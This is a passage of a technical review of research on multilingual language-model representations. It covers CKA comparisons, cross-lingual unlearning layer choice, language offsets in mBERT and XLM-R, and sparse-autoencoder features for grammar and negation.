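*From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) also applied CKA to the question of whether a model trained on standard Arabic can serve the spoken dialects. It compared an encoder for Modern Standard Arabic with ten encoders for single dialects, using 2,000 parallel sentences per city. CKA was always below 0.8, even when both models received the same sentences, and was lowest when each received sentences in its own variety.

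Separate networks differ even when they handle the same language, as Wu and colleagues' two English BERTs did. Khalak and colleagues take the 0.8 limit as a sign that the standard model misses nuances of the dialects, and vice versa, but that doesn't follow if separate networks would differ anyway.

Khalak and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's frozen vectors for tagging, entity recognition and sentiment. DziriBERT, an encoder for Algerian Arabic, had the second-highest CKA with the standard Arabic model, but its vectors worked poorly for all three tasks in standard Arabic. The amount of training data doesn't neatly explain its high CKA. DziriBERT learned from 20 million tokens, fewer than the lower-scoring Saudi and Egyptian models from another family.

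The researchers trained and tested each classifier on a single variety of Arabic, so this was not zero-shot transfer. If anything, that should favour CKA, which describes how well separately fitted classifiers agree. Still, a high CKA score did not guarantee that the vectors contained the information needed for the tasks, perhaps because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the greatest variance.

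### Choosing a layer to edit

Li and colleagues used CKA to choose which layer to change so that a model trained to forget chemistry in only three languages would forget it in every language. They reasoned that it should be a layer where the model's representations of the languages are most alike. They selected a band of layers using CKA and their language specificity score, then chose the earliest layer in that band where CKA reached its peak, which was layer 9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

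The main method pushes the layer's vectors for chemistry questions towards a fixed random vector, while holding those for history and law questions close to their original values. Li and colleagues trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and held out German, French, Hindi and Italian for testing. Averaging their results for each group of languages gives the following accuracies:

| Layer changed | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, trained languages | History and law, held-out languages |
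|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 69.3% | 51.5% |

Changing layer 2 erased the model's chemistry knowledge but also badly damaged its performance in the held-out languages. Training in a few languages protected only those languages, which resembles what happened when Muller and colleagues reset mBERT's lowest layers. Changing layers 9 and 16 made the model forget the chemistry in the held-out languages too, with little other damage.

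The failure at layer 30 is poor evidence that languages have separated by that layer. The intervention there didn't remove the model's chemistry knowledge in English either, although English was one of the training languages. A change just below the output may come too late to remove an answer that earlier layers already computed.

The chosen layer also had a much smaller advantage in other tests. In BLOOM, changing a shallow layer worked almost as well. The same was true in Llama with another method of forgetting, which kept 55.3% accuracy on history and law at a shallow layer and 58.6% at layer 9. In Qwen, changing layer 19 reduced average chemistry accuracy to 15.8%, but changing layer 23 left it at 33.7%, although CKA and the specificity score had selected a band that included both layers. Even in Llama, it isn't clear that CKA is needed to find a suitable layer, since layer 16, in the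 middle of the 32, did slightly better than layer 9.

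## Other evidence on language-neutral features

CKA subtracts each language's average vector and ignores rotations, so two languages can get a perfect score even if their representations are far apart or the same direction encodes different information in each. Other methods can measure these differences in mBERT and XLM-R. More recently, researchers have looked in generative models for individual features that work the same way in several languages.

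### Subtracting the language

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, started from the hypothesis that a sentence vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part:

v_L(s) = c_L + m(s)

Here c_L is the same for every sentence in language L, and m(s) depends only on what the sentence means. The language offset is the difference between two languages' values of c. To estimate c_L, they averaged the vectors of many Wikipedia sentences in that language. Function words occur in nearly every sentence, so they should dominate the average, while content that varies between sentences should mostly cancel out. Unlike the method Pires and colleagues used, this one doesn't require translated pairs to estimate the offset.

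Libovický and colleagues then ran two tests with and without the averages. For retrieval, they took 3,000 sentences in six languages and searched for each sentence's translation by cosine distance. For language identification, they trained a linear classifier to predict which of 73 languages a vector came from. They also tried a stronger correction for retrieval, a linear map into the English space fitted on 500 to 3,000 translated sentences.

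| Model and pooling | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, average subtracted | Retrieval, linear map | Language named, original | Language named, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, [CLS] | 63.9% | 68.4% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| mBERT, mean | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| XLM-R, mean | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% |

It may seem odd that an offset affects retrieval at all, since it moves all the French candidates by the same amount. But suppose the candidates lie at mⱼ + b, where b is the offset, and x is the English vector. With ordinary squared distance,

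‖x − (mⱼ + b)‖² = ‖x − mⱼ‖² + 2b·mⱼ + terms that are the same for every candidate

The middle term favours French sentences that lie on the English side of the French region, regardless of their meaning. Cosine distance has a similar bias.

With mean pooling, subtracting the averages removed 28% of mBERT's retrieval errors and 34% of XLM-R's, while the linear map removed nearly all of them. Most of the errors must therefore have a cause that a linear map can correct but subtracting the averages cannot, such as a rotation, or directions that vary a lot without helping to tell sentences apart. This means that treating the representations as a simple sum of two parts is only roughly right.

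The language identification scores are harder to interpret. The preliminary version of the study, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, reported a far larger drop for averaged mBERT vectors, from 91.9% to 28.5%. In theory the drop should be larger still. For a linear classifier with the standard loss and equally many sentences per language, the gradient at zero weights is proportional to the overall average vector minus the language's own average. If every language averages exactly zero, that gradient is zero, and the classifier can do no better than guess. Accuracy for Libovický and colleagues' baseline word embeddings did fall from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is about chance for 44 languages. The remaining 85% for mBERT probably means that the averages they subtracted didn't quite match those of the classifier's input vectors, so it isn't good evidence that a linear classifier can still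 identify the language once the offset is fully removed.

Libovický and colleagues also linked individual words in translated sentences, choosing the links that minimized the total cosine distance. mBERT's F1 scores against manual alignments ranged from 47.8% for English–Swedish to 76.7% for English–German. On all five language pairs, it did better than FastAlign, a statistical program trained on a million additional translated sentences. They didn't report before-and-after figures for this test, arguing that a constant shift would change all the distances equally. That isn't strictly true of cosine distance, though the offset probably matters less with only a few dozen words to choose from.

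The meaning that translations share in these vectors is fairly coarse. If it were precise, the similarity between an English sentence and its machine translation should indicate how much correction the translation needs. For English–German, the correlation between mBERT's similarity and the amount of correction needed was 0.005 after subtracting the averages and 0.163 after applying the linear map. A regression that used only the English sentence reached 0.362.

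### Retrieval layer by layer

Layer 8 was the best for retrieval in both mBERT and XLM-R, and usually for word alignment too. Hu and colleagues found much the same in XTREME, where the task was to find translated sentences in large collections of text, many of which have no translation at all. They used cosine similarity without subtracting any averages. These are the F1 scores for mBERT, with English as the other language:

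| Vectors | German | French | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], last layer | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Mean, layers 1–4 joined | 7.0 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Mean, layer 6 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| Mean, layer 7 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Mean, layer 8 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Mean, layers 9–12 joined | 54.0 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 43.1 |

The peak at layers 7 and 8 matches Del and Fishel's CKA curve for mBERT, which was highest at layer 8. It comes later than in Muller and colleagues' curve, where CKA between English and Russian peaked at layer 5. A difference in numbering could account for one layer, but Russian retrieval still gained 13 points between layers 6 and 7. Retrieval has to pick out one sentence among thousands, so it depends on finer distinctions than the few large directions that dominate CKA, and those distinctions may align between languages only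 in later layers. The offset could also explain the later peak if it shrinks relative to the rest of the vector between those layers. Running both measures on the same sentences, with the averages subtracted, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The lowest layers do much worse here than in Rahamim and Belinkov's test, where CKA picked the right batch of translations 88% of the time at layer 1. That test had eleven candidates rather than thousands, and CKA is unaffected by the offset. In the lower layers, translations may therefore be arranged similarly overall but lie too far apart, or too close to other sentences, for a direct search to find them.

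### Directions for language and for grammar

The offset could be an accident that the model makes no use of. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, tested this in XLM-R by changing its vectors and observing which words it predicted. They collected about 262,000 token vectors per language at each layer, for 88 languages. For each language A they computed the average μ_A and a set of directions V_A that captured most of the variation. The median number of directions was 335, out of a possible 768. They could then remove everything outside a language's own directions:

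Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

XLM-R predicted masked words in language A almost as well after this step, but much worse when Chang and colleagues used the average and directions of a different language, B. When they used B's directions with A's own average, most of the drop in performance disappeared, especially in the middle layers. XLM-R's representations of different languages therefore vary along similar directions around different averages.

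Comparing directions would detect the kind of rotation that left CKA at 1 in the four-sentence example. Chang and colleagues expressed the differences between languages as equivalent rotations, and the average in layers 6 to 11 was under five degrees. Large rotations of the kind that CKA misses therefore seem rare in XLM-R, at least along directions where the amount of variation differs enough to reveal them.

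The similarity that Chang and colleagues found lasted until layer 11, whereas CKA between languages in XLM-R peaks at layer 7 and then falls. The two findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues used ordinary web text and did not compare sentences with their translations. Representations of two languages can vary along the same directions by the same amounts even when a sentence and its translation have different positions along those directions. The late fall in CKA may therefore reflect a change in the positions of particular sentences, while the directions stay much the same.

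Next, Chang and colleagues moved language A's vectors towards language B by adding μ_B − μ_A and replacing whatever lay outside B's directions with B's average. The share of predicted tokens that belonged to B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and A's share fell from 75% to 21%. (B's share starts at 10% because some tokens belong to several languages.) The language that the later layers predict evidently depends on the offset.

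They used linear discriminant analysis to find directions that separate languages. This method finds the axes along which groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. Languages clustered loosely by family along these axes, and the axes from layer 8 separated languages almost equally well in layers 5 to 9. The model therefore represents language identity along similar directions throughout the layers where CKA is highest.

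The same method also found axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. Along these axes, tokens grouped by part of speech regardless of language. This is more informative than a similar result for token positions, because XLM-R receives positions as part of its input, in the same form for every language, but must infer parts of speech from the text. The evidence is limited because Chang and colleagues judged the separation by eye from plots and fitted the axes on all languages together. The result shows that a common axis for nouns and verbs exists, but not that the model uses it.

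### Fine-tuning and the language clusters

In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English for either part-of-speech tagging or natural language inference. They then trained a classifier to identify the language from the last layer's vectors. Before fine-tuning, the vectors formed visible clusters by language. Afterwards, the languages were mixed and the vectors clustered by task label instead.

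They also tried two ways of making mBERT's representations of different languages more similar during fine-tuning. Gradient reversal trains a language classifier as usual but reverses the sign of the gradient it passes to mBERT, so that mBERT's updates make the language harder to recognise. Entropy maximisation alternates between training the classifier and training mBERT to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible. The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight.

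| Score (%) | Original mBERT | Fine-tuned | Gradient reversal | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 51.2 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Language, tagging data | 78.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Language, Wikipedia | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Inference | 29.7 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Language, inference data | 49.8 | 39.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Language, Wikipedia | 97.0 | 97.2 | 1.5 | 54.3 |

Tanti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes room for the task by reducing information about language identity. The inference results only partly support this. The clusters largely dissolved, but the classifier still recognised the language of Wikipedia text 97% of the time, so the representations still contained information about language identity.

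The near-zero scores after tagging seem too low to reflect what mBERT contains. With 33 languages, random guessing would score about 3%, and always naming the same language would score about 0.2%. The language classifier had probably stopped responding to its input. It used the tagger's learning rate, which was 0.1 for the fine-tuned model, a hundred times higher than for the original model. With a smaller rate, the classifier might have recovered much of the language information.

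Both ways of forcing the languages together lowered the task scores. Weaker fine-tuning may explain some of the drop, because the search for good settings chose learning rates for mBERT that were 10 to 100 times smaller in these versions. But when Libovický and colleagues continued mBERT's pretraining with gradient reversal, retrieval also fell, from 77.6% to 75.5%. This kind of training can make the language harder to identify from a model's representations without bringing translations closer together, so there is little reason to expect it to improve transfer.

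### How researchers isolate features

A shared direction for nouns is close to what "shared features" means, but the researchers had to decide in advance to look for nouns. Examining individual neurons doesn't remove the need to choose a concept in advance, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

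A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, or feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the fᵢ at zero. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. Researchers can then change one fᵢ, put the altered vector back into the model and see what the model does.

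A transcoder works like an autoencoder but reproduces the output of a layer's feed-forward network instead of its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of all later layers, which lets researchers trace how features affect each other.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* uses this tool to measure how evenly each feature is active across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. If p_L is the share of a feature's activity that falls in language L, its multilingual score is

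H = −Σ_L p_L log p_L / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In 12-layer generative models, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell near the output, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. In a model trained without English, the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. A four-layer model did not show this pattern.

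This measure rises and then falls across the layers. It avoids both of CKA's limitations because it tracks whether the same feature is active in each language. But a high score doesn't show that a feature represents meaning, since a feature that responded to the start of every sentence would also score 1.

### Shared grammatical features

To test what shared features do, Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a classifier on the middle layer's vectors. They found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier and compared the lists across languages.

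The overlap for a single concept reached about 50%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the features that at least two languages shared lowered the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop.

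The autoencoders learned mainly from English text, so they may have few features for things that English lacks, which would make sharing look more common than it is. The removal experiment tests the added classifiers, not the model's own use of grammar. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. However, they had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, often beyond the values that occur naturally, and some outputs became nonsense.

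### Moving negation between languages

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, ran a stricter test on six generative models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), they used the language model GPT-5.4-mini to generate 350 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation. From 150 of these pairs, they computed the average difference between the vectors at one layer:

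d = average of (h_negated − h_affirmative)

They then gave the model a sentence to translate and added a multiple of d to the vectors of the source text. For example, if the French sentence means "My father prunes the rosebush", adding d should produce "My father does not prune the rosebush". Subtracting d from the vectors of a negated sentence should remove the negation. An attempt counted as a success only if the negation changed as intended and the translation was in the right language, free of repetition and otherwise unchanged in content.

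The direction from English sentences worked in all four languages, adding negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Random directions usually had no effect. In the three models with available autoencoders, changing one feature was enough to control negation across languages. The effects also appeared in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which Nguyen and colleagues had not used to find the directions.

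Adding the English negation direction to a French sentence negates it, so the later layers must respond to that direction in both languages. No similarity score could have shown this. CKA could still be 1 if the model represented negation along different directions in English and French, but then adding the English direction would not negate a French sentence. Negation transferred without a rotation within one multilingual model, whereas in the earlier experiment with separate English and German models, a fact could be transferred between languages only after a rotation.

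The result also corrects an impression left by Brinkmann and colleagues, who, as Nguyen and colleagues note, had found only weak sharing of negation features. Two languages can evidently respond to a common direction even when their top-ranked features differ.

However, the intervention was strong. Nguyen and colleagues added two, four or six times the natural difference to every token of the source sentence. This shows that the direction is enough to control negation, but the models may normally rely on other signals too. Three of the four main settings translated into English, so they test how a model reads negation in different languages more than how it expresses it. Other target languages gave nearly identical directions, which makes this less of a concern.

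All of these feature studies used generative models, so they don't show that mBERT or XLM-R works the same way. For the encoders, Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers for different languages used the same neurons to detect the same concepts. They add that such findings are difficult to confirm by intervention because changing a neuron often affects unrelated concepts. Chang and colleagues did intervene in XLM-R, but they changed the language of its predictions, not a feature of meaning.
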